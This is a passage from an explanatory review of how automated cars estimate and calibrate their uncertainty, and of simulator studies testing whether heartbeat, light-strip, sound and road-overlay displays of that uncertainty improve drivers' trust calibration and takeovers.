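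Many cars may have no suitable uncertainty figure to display. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), developers rarely build uncertainty estimates into planning or control and use them mainly for diagnosis.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model

Suppose the software can't estimate precisely how far away a cyclist is. Rain may be disturbing the sensor's signal, or the cyclist may be riding a type of cargo bike that was missing from the training data. Researchers call uncertainty from noise in the data aleatoric, and uncertainty from gaps in what the model has learned epistemic. Training on examples of that cargo bike would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but not the noise from the rain.

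Developers can estimate the noise by training a network to give a spread along with its best estimate. To estimate the gaps, they compare several answers to the same input. In an ensemble, the answers come from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree about situations that were common in the data and disagree about rare ones. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. It runs one network several times and switches off a random part of it on each run.

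Chugh and Dorn add the two kinds of uncertainty together. For a single distance, the rule is:

**Total variance = average of the networks' own variances + variance of their best estimates**

In an invented example, three networks predict that a van will be 60, 62 and 64 metres ahead in three seconds, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres. The noise contributes 3², or 9, to the variance. The best estimates differ from their mean by 2, 0 and 2 metres, so the gaps contribute (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or 2.7. The total variance is 11.7, or a standard deviation of 3.4 metres.

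Now suppose the vehicle is a tractor, which rarely appeared on motorways in the networks' training data, and they predict 50, 62 and 74 metres. Each network still gives a standard deviation of 3 metres, but the combined standard deviation rises to 10.2 metres. Using only one of these networks would leave out most of the uncertainty.

In Chugh and Dorn's results, noise made up a large part of the total uncertainty. The total was only a rough guide to the actual error. Its correlation with the error was 0.34 for dropout and 0.33 for the ensemble, which accounts for about 11% of the variation in the errors. On a display, the figure would often rise before an accurate prediction and stay low before a poor one. The recordings came from a drone above the road, so they didn't include the blind spots of a car's own sensors.

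Ensembles can fail in those blind spots. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) warns that the networks may not disagree about a vehicle hidden behind another one. If everything in view is easy to predict, they can all give the same answer without accounting for the hidden vehicle. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on a driving system, points out that ensembles also take more resources to deploy because developers have to train several models.

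### When a confidence figure is right

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the rate of success. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each made with 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration in this sense describes only the machine's figure, whereas trust calibration also depends on how much the driver trusts the machine.

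Suppose a car reports 90% confidence on 200 stretches of road and fails on 40 of them. It succeeded on only 80%, so it was overconfident by 10 percentage points. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a car with a true success rate of 90% would fail on about 20 stretches, give or take 4. Four failures on 20 stretches would be weaker evidence of overconfidence. The success rate is again 80%, but a car with a true rate of 90% would fail 4 or more times in about 13% of such tests.

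A car gives many different confidence figures, so researchers sort the cases into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

**ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |success rate in group b − average confidence in group b|**

Here n is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in group b, and Σ means the sum over all groups. Suppose the same car also reports 60% confidence on another 300 stretches and succeeds on 195 of them, or 65%. The ECE is (200/500) × 0.10 + (300/500) × 0.05 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. The car was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, but the gaps don't cancel out because the formula uses only their size. Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group (here, 10 points) and suits uses where a single bad group could be dangerous.

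To help a driver decide when to look up, the figure has to separate easy stretches from hard ones as well as have a low calibration error. Suppose 150 of the 200 stretches were clear and 50 were foggy, and that 6 of the failures happened in clear air and 34 in fog. If the car had reported 80% on every stretch, its calibration error would have been zero, but the driver would have seen the same figure on the clear stretches, where the car succeeded 96% of the time, as on the foggy ones, where it succeeded 32% of the time.

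Shah and colleagues found a real case of this. Their simplest prediction method assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and direction, and always gave the same uncertainty. For predictions 3 seconds ahead, it had a lower calibration error than either learned model, both of which were underconfident. But it was by far the worst on another measure, which is based on how much probability a method gave to the paths vehicles actually took.

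Developers can correct a badly calibrated figure after training. Guo and colleagues found that dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, chosen using data held back from training, was often enough. The corrected figure is less accurate when new data differ from the data used for the correction. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested a camera detector and one that used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, under normal conditions and with simulated disturbances such as overly bright images.

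| Detector | Calibration error, normal data | Calibration error, disturbed data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, uncorrected | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera, corrected | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Lidar, uncorrected | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar, corrected | 1.9% | 7.1% |

The correction removed at least as many percentage points of error on disturbed data as on normal data. But the remaining error was still larger on disturbed data, about two and a half times as large for the camera and almost four times for lidar, and those are the conditions in which a driver would most need a good figure. The team's own method, which also considers how closely an object resembles those in the training data, reduced the errors on disturbed data only slightly further, to 7.2% and 6.9%. Ensembles of six networks and six runs with dropout were no better calibrated than the uncorrected detectors, partly because the step that combined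 their outputs tended to merge small objects close together, such as traffic cones.

Better calibration doesn't improve the detector itself. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a test on foggy street scenes in which a correction improved the confidence figures, but the detector still located objects less accurately than in clear air. That would be acceptable for a display, since the driver needs to know that the car is detecting objects poorly. But the paper also reports that detectors in unfamiliar conditions err mainly by missing objects, and a missed object has no confidence score.

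### What one figure hides

A single figure for the whole car doesn't show which function is in doubt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one car's confidence is 99% for the lane, 98% for surrounding objects and 70% for what other drivers will do. A second car's confidence is 70% for the lane and at least 98% for the rest. If each display shows only the lowest figure, both show 70%, but the first driver should watch the neighbouring cars and the second should be ready to steer. Some displays therefore show the functions separately, which a later section covers.

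Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, make the same argument for robots. They score uncertainty about what the robot sees separately from uncertainty about whether its plan follows the rules, because each calls for a different remedy. A robot that may have misidentified an object can look again, but looking again won't fix a poor plan if the robot has identified everything correctly.

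Xu and colleagues warn that averaging over another driver's possible intentions can also understate the danger of an unlikely one. For example, a vehicle might have a 95% chance of going straight, with a collision probability of 0.1%, and a 5% chance of turning across the car's path, with a collision probability of 60%. The average is about 3%, far below the 60% for the turn. However, their own solution is to plan only for the most likely intention. In this example, the car would plan using only the 0.1% figure and drive on, even though the average exceeds the 1% limit.

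### Doubt about a pedestrian and the need for a driver

A low score from a detector doesn't always mean that the car needs its driver. The score is readily available, but it only reflects how sure the detector is about what an object is. For example, a detector may be only 55% confident that a distant shape is a pedestrian, but if the shape is behind a fence, the car will drive the same way whatever it is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Uncertainty Matters* that even a confident detection can lead to an unsafe decision when the object is close to the car's path.

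Their software therefore checks whether the uncertainty affects the plan. It simulates driving through several plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much better the plan would be if the true version were known. The car queries a larger AI model over the network only when the expected improvement is big enough. In simulation, this halved the number of unnecessary queries compared with querying at fixed intervals. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a related approach to asking an expert for advice, but measures an ensemble's disagreement about the outcomes of the car's possible actions rather than about what the objects are.

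A car could use similar calculations to decide when it needs its driver, but they would also have to account for whether the car can resolve the doubt itself, for instance by slowing down until it can identify the shape, and whether the driver can do better in the time available. In thick fog, a person who has just looked up from a film may see no further than the camera does. A figure for how much the car needs its driver would have to combine all of this, and a pedestrian detector's score covers only a small part of it.

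### Where the figures in driver experiments came from

Most experiments on uncertainty displays avoided these problems because the experimenters decided what the display would show. In the study by Kunze and colleagues, the displayed heartbeat followed the visibility in the simulated fog rather than a model's estimate. It rose linearly from 50 beats per minute at a visibility of about a kilometre to 140 at 91 metres, so the four levels of fog corresponded to 50, 80, 110 and 140 beats per minute. Other experimenters tied their displays to snow or to a scripted event.

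Such a display is correct by design. Kunze and colleagues chose fog partly because its droplets scatter lidar light, which makes it realistic for uncertainty to rise as fog thickens. But the display showed the visibility, which drivers could also judge for themselves, and not a measured chance that the automation would fail. The experiment shows how people respond to a figure that always follows the conditions. A figure like Chugh and Dorn's, which is only loosely related to the actual error, would sometimes rise on a clear road for no visible reason, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

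Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, came closer to real conditions. They note that earlier displays of planned paths relied on assumptions about how the software might work. In the second of two online studies, 238 people watched a video of a real drive, overlaid with the output of working prediction and planning software. The viewers weren't driving, so the study can't show how drivers would use such a display in a takeover.

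## Whether uncertainty displays improve trust calibration and takeovers

An uncertainty display can improve a takeover only by changing what the driver does beforehand, because it can't steer the car or point to the obstacle. Kunze and colleagues expected the benefit to come through a series of steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | Evidence that it works | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| From display to trust | Trust falls as the displayed uncertainty rises | The driver doesn't notice the change or doesn't believe it |
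| From trust to attention | Drivers look up more when they trust the car less | The driver watches the display instead of the road |
| From attention to situation awareness | Drivers who look up more know more about the traffic | There is nothing informative to see |
| From situation awareness to takeover | Drivers who know more keep a larger margin and steer more smoothly | The hazard appears after the last glance |

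A display can also improve takeovers without affecting trust. If it flashes or beeps when uncertainty rises, drivers may look up simply because the signal caught their attention, as they did with the early beeps that van der Heiden and colleagues tested. If that accounts for most of the benefit, a plain early warning would work as well as a display that shows many levels of uncertainty.

### Pilots who could see the confidence change

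The most direct evidence that a changing confidence figure improves calibration comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half received continual updates on its current confidence.

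Pilots with the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The estimates matter most here because they can be compared directly with the system's actual accuracy. Few driving experiments include such a comparison.

However, the pilots were flying the aircraft themselves and deciding whether to accept advice. The experiment supports the claim that displaying uncertainty affects trust, but it didn't test whether a driver absorbed in a film would notice the figure or look at the road because of it.

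### A symbol that raised trust and bars that lowered it

In driving simulators, such displays have both raised and lowered trust. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed a symbol of an uncertain face to some drivers but not others while they were busy with other tasks. All the drivers experienced both high and low reliability. When the automation failed, those with the symbol had a longer time to collision. They also seemed to have better situation awareness and to understand better that the automation could fail, and they rated the automation higher on trust and acceptance.

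*Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a University of Toronto thesis, reports an average gain of 1.1 seconds in minimum time to collision. Hopkins adds that the face appeared only 3 seconds before an unclear situation, so it was more like a short early warning than a continuous display. Only some of those situations required the driver to act.

Helldin and colleagues tested a continuously updated display in the same year, with 59 drivers in simulated snow. Seven stacked boxes on the dashboard emptied as visibility fell. A red marker beside the second box showed the level at which the car could no longer guarantee its performance. Drivers who saw the boxes took over faster but trusted the automation less than drivers who didn't.

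Calibration can improve whether drivers' trust rises or falls, depending on where it starts. Suppose the automation handles 70% of difficult stretches. Drivers who expected it to handle 95% and now expect 80% are closer to the truth, and so are drivers whose estimate rose from 45% to 60%.

The two groups may also have been rating different things. A car that shows when it is uncertain before it fails is safer to rely on than an otherwise identical car that fails without warning, so the drivers who saw the face could reasonably trust the whole system more. The drivers in the snow may have been judging only how well the automation would handle the weather. Both explanations are plausible, but average ratings don't show how closely trust matched the car's ability, so they can't confirm either one.

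A third possibility is that the boxes lowered trust because they didn't show what was causing the uncertainty. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) suggests this and cites a 2022 study by Peintner and colleagues in which bars and percentages also reduced trust. If this is right, a few words such as "heavy snow" beside the boxes might have helped. The explanation is less convincing for Helldin's experiment, where drivers could see the snow themselves.

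In Helldin's study, drivers who saw the boxes trusted the automation less, yet they spent longer on other tasks and looked away from the road more. They still took over faster. These results are evidence against the idea that lower trust makes drivers watch the road. Perhaps the drivers relied on the display to know when to look up, so they could ignore the road while the boxes were full, which saves effort as long as the display is right.

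Stockert, Richardson and Lienkamp got different results in 2015 with a display that, as Hopkins describes it, showed the car's confidence as a bar that changed from green to yellow to red. With the bar, drivers trusted the adaptive cruise control more, but they did less of their other task and braked about 4 seconds sooner when the automation failed. Overall trust is therefore a poor guide to how attentive drivers will be.

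### A heartbeat in the fog

Kunze and colleagues measured every step in one experiment. Half of their 34 drivers saw the heartbeat quicken as the fog thickened, and the other half drove without the display. The table shows the main results. The changes in trust come from a statistical model fitted to the ratings.

| Measure | Without the heartbeat | With the heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in trust from the clearest conditions to the thickest fog | 2 points | 48 points |
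| Correct answers about the surrounding traffic | 49% | 68% |
| Minimum time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Maximum sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Takeover time | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |
| Effort on a seven-point scale | 3.71 | 5.53 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in takeover time.

The trust result is surprising because all the drivers could see the fog. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, drivers without any display lost trust in their car during heavy rain, but that car also swerved. The car in the fog kept a steady 70 mph, so drivers who did not see the heartbeat display had no sign that the fog affected it.

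Kunze and colleagues warned all the drivers that the automation could fail, but introduced only one group to a heartbeat display that linked the automation's uncertainty to the conditions. A sentence before the drive, such as "fog weakens the sensors", might have achieved some of the same effect more simply. A third group that heard the sentence but had no display would show how much the display adds.

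Eye tracking supports the idea that the heartbeat display affected drivers' attention. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover request, when the fog was thickest, drivers with the display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than in the 40 clear seconds before that, and 22 points less on the search task. Drivers without it divided their attention in much the same way in both periods.

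The evidence for better situation awareness is weaker. Each driver answered four questions, and those with the heartbeat got 46 of 68 answers right, compared with 33 of 68 for the others. The significance test (p = 0.037) treated all 136 answers as independent. But a driver who had just looked up would probably do well on several questions, and even a modest correlation between answers would raise the p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold. Most of the difference also came from two of the four questions.

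### What the drivers could have known

The fog limited how much earlier glances at the road could have helped drivers take over. When the request came, the stopped vehicle was 7 seconds away at 70 mph, or about 219 metres, but visibility was 91 metres. Even drivers who had watched the road closely would not have seen the vehicle for another 4 seconds if their speed stayed the same.

They could, however, have noticed the vehicle passing on the right and how little of the road they could see. This fits the results. Both groups responded in a little over 2 seconds, while the obstacle was still out of sight, but those with the heartbeat kept a larger margin and swerved less sharply. Knowing that a vehicle was alongside would help a driver decide whether to brake or change lanes, even if it didn't speed up the first response.

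The extra margin was 1.12 seconds, or 35 metres at the original speed. With only 17 drivers in each group and one takeover each, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.1 seconds. Of the four takeover measures the researchers compared, takeover time and braking showed no significant difference. A strict correction for four comparisons would leave only the difference in sideways acceleration significant.

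Kunze and colleagues had a good reason to use a single takeover. Drivers who have to take over every few minutes will expect the next one, so they poorly represent drivers whose cars rarely fail. But the drivers in the study had just completed 30 to 40 minutes of practice that included several emergency manoeuvres. Someone whose last takeover was months ago might respond quite differently, with or without a display.

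### Whether the effect depended on trust

The heartbeat display changed both trust and attention, but this doesn't show that one change caused the other. Whenever the displayed heart rate rose, the screen also flashed red for half a second, which Kunze and colleagues added to attract attention. Drivers may have looked up because of the flash and separately lowered their trust because of the number.

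The study's figures suggest that trust was only part of the explanation. On average, drivers solved 0.064 more search tasks per minute for each extra percentage point of trust, so a drop of 48 points would go with about 3 fewer tasks per minute. The drivers with the heartbeat solved about 11 fewer per minute in the thickest fog than in the clearest conditions. Trust probably mattered more than this calculation implies, because a rating from a single question is noisy, which tends to weaken its measured relationship with anything else. Even so, much of the change seems to have had another cause.

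The direct relationship between trust and looking is also uncertain. As expected, drivers who reported lower trust looked at the road and instruments more often. The paper gives a p-value of 0.039 for this relationship, but its stated degrees of freedom, which reflect how much independent data the test had, would give a p-value just above 0.05.

A better test would give a third group the red flash without the heartbeat or the number. If those drivers looked up just as often and took over just as well, the display's four levels would have added little. If they looked up at the flash but then went straight back to the search task, that would suggest drivers also need to know how uncertain the car still is.

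### What the display cost

Drivers with the heartbeat display spent about 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request. During that time they were watching neither the road nor the search task. In interviews, drivers particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes.

The higher effort rating is one of the study's best-supported results (p < 0.001). The other five workload ratings, including mental demand and frustration, did not differ significantly. The display also didn't seem to make drivers anxious. Their heart rates didn't follow the one on the screen, and rose by only about one beat per minute after the takeover request in both groups.

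Drivers with the heartbeat display also solved fewer search tasks when it showed the lowest uncertainty. This is a loss at Level 3, where the main attraction is that the driver can do something else.

A more detailed display can make this worse. Hopkins describes a 2018 study by Kraft and colleagues that compared a full display of what the car had recognised, such as lane markings and the vehicle ahead, with a simpler one. Drivers were more accepting of the full version, but they spent significantly more time looking at it instead of the road. The next section covers displays that try to avoid this by using light, vibration or other signals that drivers can notice without looking directly at them.

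### A running display against a takeover request

Most studies compare an uncertainty display with no display, but a Level 3 car has to issue a takeover request, so manufacturers need to know how much the display adds to that request. Hopkins compared the two in a simulator with 36 drivers aged 25 to 30. The car steered and controlled its speed, as in partial automation, and the drivers could do a word-matching task on a tablet.

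One group saw the seven boxes, which Hopkins adapted from Helldin and colleagues. The boxes began to empty in earnest 26 seconds before a failure. With 6 seconds left, they fell below the threshold and turned orange, and the car beeped. The other group got only a takeover request at the 6-second point, an orange symbol of hands on a wheel with the same beep. Both groups also drove without either display.

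The automation failed in two ways. At a junction, it followed the edge of the road into a turning lane instead of going straight on, a weakness the drivers had learned about in training. On a straight road, it suddenly veered to the right for no visible reason. The table shows how many drivers took over before the car went off course.

| Failure | Request group, no display | Request group, with request | Boxes group, no display | Boxes group, with boxes |
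|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn at a junction | 5% | 37% | 18% | 94% |
| Sudden swerve on a straight road | 0% | 41% | 0% | 82% |

Allowing for how each group drove without a display, drivers took over about 2 seconds earlier with the boxes than with the request. With either display, almost everyone had their hands on the wheel before the failure, and the groups did not differ significantly in when they put them there. But drivers with the request tended to hold the wheel and wait to see what the car would do.

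Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was not fair. A failure followed every time the boxes emptied, so drivers with the boxes got 20 seconds of extra warning that was always correct. The experiments on early notice found that drivers benefit from extra time even when the warning contains no other information. Hopkins also told the drivers with the boxes that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the threshold, but told the other group only to take over when the request appeared. That difference in instructions could explain some of the early takeovers.

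At the junction, drivers with the boxes steered more smoothly than drivers with the request, but on the straight road there was no clear difference. Hopkins suggests that the emptying boxes led drivers to look up, and that this helped only when they could see what was about to happen. On the straight road, they would have seen nothing unusual. If that's right, an uncertainty display is most useful when the source of the trouble is visible, and adding a reason would help when it isn't.

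This explanation holds only if the boxes drew drivers' attention to the road, and the evidence for that is weak. In the 30 seconds before the swerve, drivers used the tablet 40% less with the boxes and 26% less with the request than they did without a display. The difference between the two displays was not significant, even though the boxes had been emptying for most of that time and the request appeared only at the end.

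Both displays raised trust by roughly half a point to one point on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between them. Helldin's drivers trusted the automation less with almost the same boxes. One likely reason for the different results is that Hopkins's drivers compared the boxes with a car that went wrong without any warning. Hopkins also dropped the distrust questions from the usual questionnaire and added one about people's comfort with doing the tablet task, so the two sets of ratings may not measure quite the same thing.

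### Three days of visible mistakes

Experiments that last less than a day can't show whether drivers get used to a display. Jansen and colleagues had 50 people watch six eight-minute videos of city traffic online, one each morning and evening for three days. An overlay coloured the vehicles, people and road signs that the software had detected. Icons above pedestrians showed whether the software predicted that they would cross.

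Unlike the heartbeat, this overlay showed the output of working neural networks, including their errors. Viewers had to infer how uncertain the software was from flickering icons and badly fitting outlines, because the overlay didn't include an estimate of uncertainty. The study concerned cars at Levels 4 and 5, and nobody had to take over.

Average trust on a five-point scale rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Ratings of safety and predictability also rose, while mental workload and self-rated situation awareness didn't change. Jansen and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure to such displays can build trust and help people form realistic expectations.

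Trust clearly rose, but the study can't show that the overlay caused it. Everyone saw the overlay, and six rides without an accident might have raised trust just as much without it. It is also doubtful that higher trust meant better calibration. The networks processed the videos after filming, so their mistakes had no effect on how the car drove. When the software marked a statue as a person or missed people at a bus stop, the ride continued just as smoothly. Viewers could have learned that detection errors are harmless, which would be a dangerous belief in a car that relies on its detector to brake.

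Of the 25 viewers who left comments, ten complained about wrong or unstable markings, and several of these said the changing icons made them anxious or unsure. This suggests that people can see the software's limits when they study its raw output. Raw output is less suitable for a driver who is doing something else and has only a moment to judge whether to look up.

### Displays that were right when it mattered

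In the experiments by Hopkins and by Kunze and colleagues, the display gave drivers good guidance before every failure. Hopkins's boxes emptied each time, and the only takeover in the fog came when the heartbeat was at its fastest. Real drivers would see many high readings with no failure afterwards. Suppose the heartbeat quickens on 100 foggy stretches and the driver has to take over on two of them. It still makes sense to look up every time, because the driver can't know which two will go wrong, but after a few weeks many people might stop.

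Beller, Heesen and Vollrath's results are somewhat reassuring because their symbol helped even though only some of the unclear situations required the driver to act. But their experiment couldn't show whether the benefit would last through months of commuting. Kunze and colleagues cite a longer simulator study by Large and colleagues in which people began to miss changes after monitoring an uncertainty display for a long time.

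Simulators may also exaggerate the benefit of uncertainty displays. A driver who ignores thick fog in a simulator is in no danger. On a real motorway, the same driver might look up without prompting, so the display would help less.

The opposite error, a failure while the display shows high confidence, could leave drivers worse off than having no display (a later section covers failures that the car doesn't detect). The risk would be greatest for drivers who look away for longer because the display shows that all is well, as Helldin's drivers seem to have done. The drivers with the heartbeat display had not picked up this habit. Even in clear conditions, they looked at the road, the instruments or the display about ten more times a minute than the other group. But they had used the display for only 20 minutes, and some of the extra glances went to the heartbeat.

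## Ways of showing uncertainty that take less attention

A display on the instrument panel works only when the driver looks at it, so drivers using the heartbeat display tested by Kunze and colleagues had to keep checking it for changes. Researchers have since tried signaling uncertainty through peripheral vision, touch or sound. Others have drawn it onto the road ahead, where the driver should be looking when uncertainty rises.

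### A light strip and a vibrating seat

Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, replaced the heartbeat with a strip of light along the top of the centre console and motors in the seat. The strip stayed dark while uncertainty was very low. As uncertainty rose, it lit up, grew wider, turned red and, at the highest level, pulsed. Width and colour carried the same information so that colour-blind drivers could follow it.

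Earlier tests shaped this design. In one, 25 people felt various seat vibrations and rated how clearly each signalled that the car was "struggling" more, or less, than before. The best pattern for "more" scored 5.7 out of 7, while no pattern for "less" scored above 3.3. Vibration seems to feel like a warning whatever its rhythm, so Kunze used it only to signal rises in uncertainty.

Twenty-four drivers then used both displays, each on a 20-minute simulated motorway drive through changing fog. They did a search task on a tablet and had to take over once per drive, 7 seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle.

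| Measure | Heartbeat | Light strip and seat |
|---|---|---|
| Time until drivers looked at the road after uncertainty first rose | 7.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Time spent looking at the road at the highest uncertainty | 32% | 45% |
| Time spent looking at the display at the highest uncertainty | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.50 s | 3.50 s |
| Takeover time | 1.99 s | 1.25 s |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 5.25 | 3.08 |
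| Effort (higher is worse) | 5.17 | 3.13 |

Only the difference in takeover time could easily be due to chance. The first row shows the weakness of the instrument panel most clearly, because drivers with the heartbeat took longer to react to a change than the 7 seconds they would get in an emergency.

Trust fell by about 19 percentage points for each step up in uncertainty, and the two displays didn't differ significantly. But drivers with the light strip looked at the road more when it mattered. Their advantage therefore seems to come from noticing the change rather than from trusting the car less, which fits the suspicion that any uncertainty display helps partly by working as an alert.

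The evidence for safer takeovers is weaker than the evidence for lower workload. The true gain in time to collision could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8 seconds. Sideways acceleration was about the same with both displays, and none of the three takeover measures would remain significant after a strict correction for testing all three. The new display also differed from the old one in several ways at once. It used touch as well as sight, dropped the number, and sat directly above the tablet the drivers were working on. A driver looking at a phone in their lap might miss the light, though they would still feel the seat.

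Twenty of the 24 drivers preferred the light strip. One said they would certainly notice more light but might miss a changed number. The three who preferred the heartbeat mostly liked having driving information in its usual place, and some drivers said this made them monitor the car more actively. The saved glances didn't let people get more done. When uncertainty was lowest, they solved about 31 search tasks a minute with the strip and 30 with the heartbeat.

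Drivers also have to learn what an abstract signal means. Five interface experts reviewed the design before the driving study, and one of their most serious complaints was that the meanings of the colours were hard to remember. Kunze proposes a short introduction for new users, which works for a car's owner but less well for someone who has just hired the car.

### Music that changes pitch

Drivers can hear a signal without glancing at a display. Chen and Chen (2021), in *Manipulating music to communicate automation reliability in conditionally automated driving*, changed the pitch of background music to signal three levels of reliability. The 36 drivers in their simulator study heard these changes continuously, intermittently or not at all.

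Drivers with the feedback monitored the driving more and looked up sooner after a takeover request. They also steered better in a takeover that required a lot of manoeuvring. There was some evidence that continuous feedback worked better than intermittent feedback, perhaps because drivers' glance patterns differed between the two.

Using music to show uncertainty is clever because many drivers already have it on, but it depends on them being free to listen, which they aren't if they are watching a film or talking on the phone. The experiment covered only one choice of music, and a change of pitch that stands out in a familiar tune may go unnoticed in an unfamiliar one.

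### Several senses at once, in partial automation

In partial automation the driver should already be watching the road, so a display is instead meant to show that the car is about to stop steering or controlling its speed. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, combined an indicator of how close the automation was to its limits with short abstract sounds, and with forces and vibrations in the steering wheel. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used either this interface or a basic visual one in three simulator sessions over three weeks.

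Unlike the heartbeat, this indicator relies partly on information that some cars already have. Lane centring hands back the steering when a bend would cause too much sideways acceleration, which equals the speed squared divided by the radius of the bend. At 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, a bend with a radius of 250 metres produces 2.5 m/s², and one of 200 metres produces 3.1 m/s². If the steering function's limit were 3 m/s², a car with a good map could calculate before the second bend that it would have to hand back the steering. The margin to a known limit is more dependable than a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty, but it exists only for limits that engineers can specify.

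The combined interface directed drivers' attention more appropriately, made them more aware of what the automation was doing and raised their trust, but these effects depended on the situation (bends, worn road markings, traffic jams or fog). Drivers also learned more about the automation's limits without necessarily driving better when it stopped. Experiments on reasons for takeover requests found the same pattern. Because the study always used the sounds, the steering wheel and the indicator together, it can't show which of them helped.

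### Separate figures for steering and speed

In *Function-Specific Uncertainty Communication in Automated Driving*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019) gave drivers separate uncertainty information for different functions, because a single figure for the whole car doesn't show which function is uncertain. The effect on takeovers depended on driving experience, and less experienced drivers benefited most. In interviews, drivers described the extra workload as a major drawback.

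The benefit to novices matches Xie and Yuan's result with recommended actions. The extra workload is also unsurprising, because the symbols gave drivers more to read in the instrument panel, which already required too many glances. Some of the workload may come from the location rather than the detail.

Overlaying the symbols on the driver's view of the road might reduce the attention they take. In *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018), overlaid graphics marked the lane to show uncertainty about steering, and bars ahead of the car showed uncertainty about braking and accelerating. Forty-six people sorted pictures of three levels of uncertainty, each drawn in 11 designs, by how urgent they looked. They then rated how well each design suited the purpose.

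Colour worked best. People put blue, purple and red in almost perfectly consistent order, and gave colour 83 points out of 100 for steering and 79 for speed. Transparency came second for steering, with 68 points, and the rate of flashing narrowly came second for speed, with 59.

Some mapmaking conventions for showing uncertainty failed. Maps blur an edge to mark doubtful data, but people tended to treat sharper edges as more urgent. Uncertainty means vague information to a mapmaker, but to a driver it means that they may soon have to act. People in pilot tests also struggled with the idea of a system's "uncertainty", so the researchers asked about urgency instead.

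People took the test at a monitor, not in a moving car. They saw all three levels side by side, whereas a driver sees one at a time and has to recognise it from memory. Each person judged only steering or only speed, so the study does not show whether drawing on the road solves the workload problem.

### Drawing predictions onto the road

A car can also display the path it predicts for each vehicle. The driver then sees which vehicle's path is uncertain, which a light strip cannot show. In the first of Colley and colleagues' two online studies on uncertain trajectories, 280 people compared ways of drawing these paths in a simulated scene. Each path was a single line, a double line as wide as the vehicle, or a cone that widened with distance. Colour again conveyed uncertainty best.

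In the second study, which used video of a real drive, drawing the car's own planned path raised trust, and drawing the predicted paths of other vehicles made people feel safer. Neither result shows that trust was better calibrated. A smooth line that matches what the car does next is reassuring, but until the first bad plan, it would be just as reassuring in a car that often plans badly.

The drawings also have drawbacks. Colley and colleagues dropped one design, in which the size of the path showed the uncertainty, because it cluttered scenes with many vehicles. An earlier experiment summarised in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load, while showing the car's own path raised trust. Hardware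 is also an obstacle, because the drawings need to cover much of the windscreen. Colley's team gives the example of a Volkswagen head-up display, which projects information into the driver's forward view and measures only 217 by 88 millimetres.

The biggest limitation of these drawings is that they help only drivers who are looking through the windscreen. Drivers watching the road no longer have to look down at the instrument panel, but drivers watching a film still have to look up at the road. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (2024) tested a head-up display of uncertainty on 215 people who were watching entertaining videos in a simulator. Seeing Machines, a driver-monitoring company whose staff co-wrote the study, reports in a summary under the same title (2026) that the display by itself may reduce attention to driving and lead people to misjudge the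 situation.

Intermittent interruptions worked better because they made people switch between the video and the road. People remembered about the same amount of the video across versions and rated them equally usable. The company considers combining interruptions with the display most promising. It has a commercial interest in systems that respond to where drivers look, but the result agrees with Kunze's: a driver absorbed in something else first needs a signal that interrupts.

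### What a percentage tells people

A percentage is the most precise way to show uncertainty and looks the easiest to understand. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty on Display*, tested one on pedestrians. Twenty-six people in virtual reality crossed a street at night in front of a driverless car, which always stopped for them and projected a green zebra crossing onto the road. In two versions, a screen on the front of the car also showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In two others, the car slowed down, sped up again and then stopped, moving more erratically when its confidence was low.

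People found the percentage clearer than the movement, and it made them feel safer and trust the car more. But the comparison was biased towards the percentage, because the car braked evenly whenever it showed a number, whereas even the "confident" movement involved accelerating towards the pedestrian. That would worry most people whatever it was meant to express.

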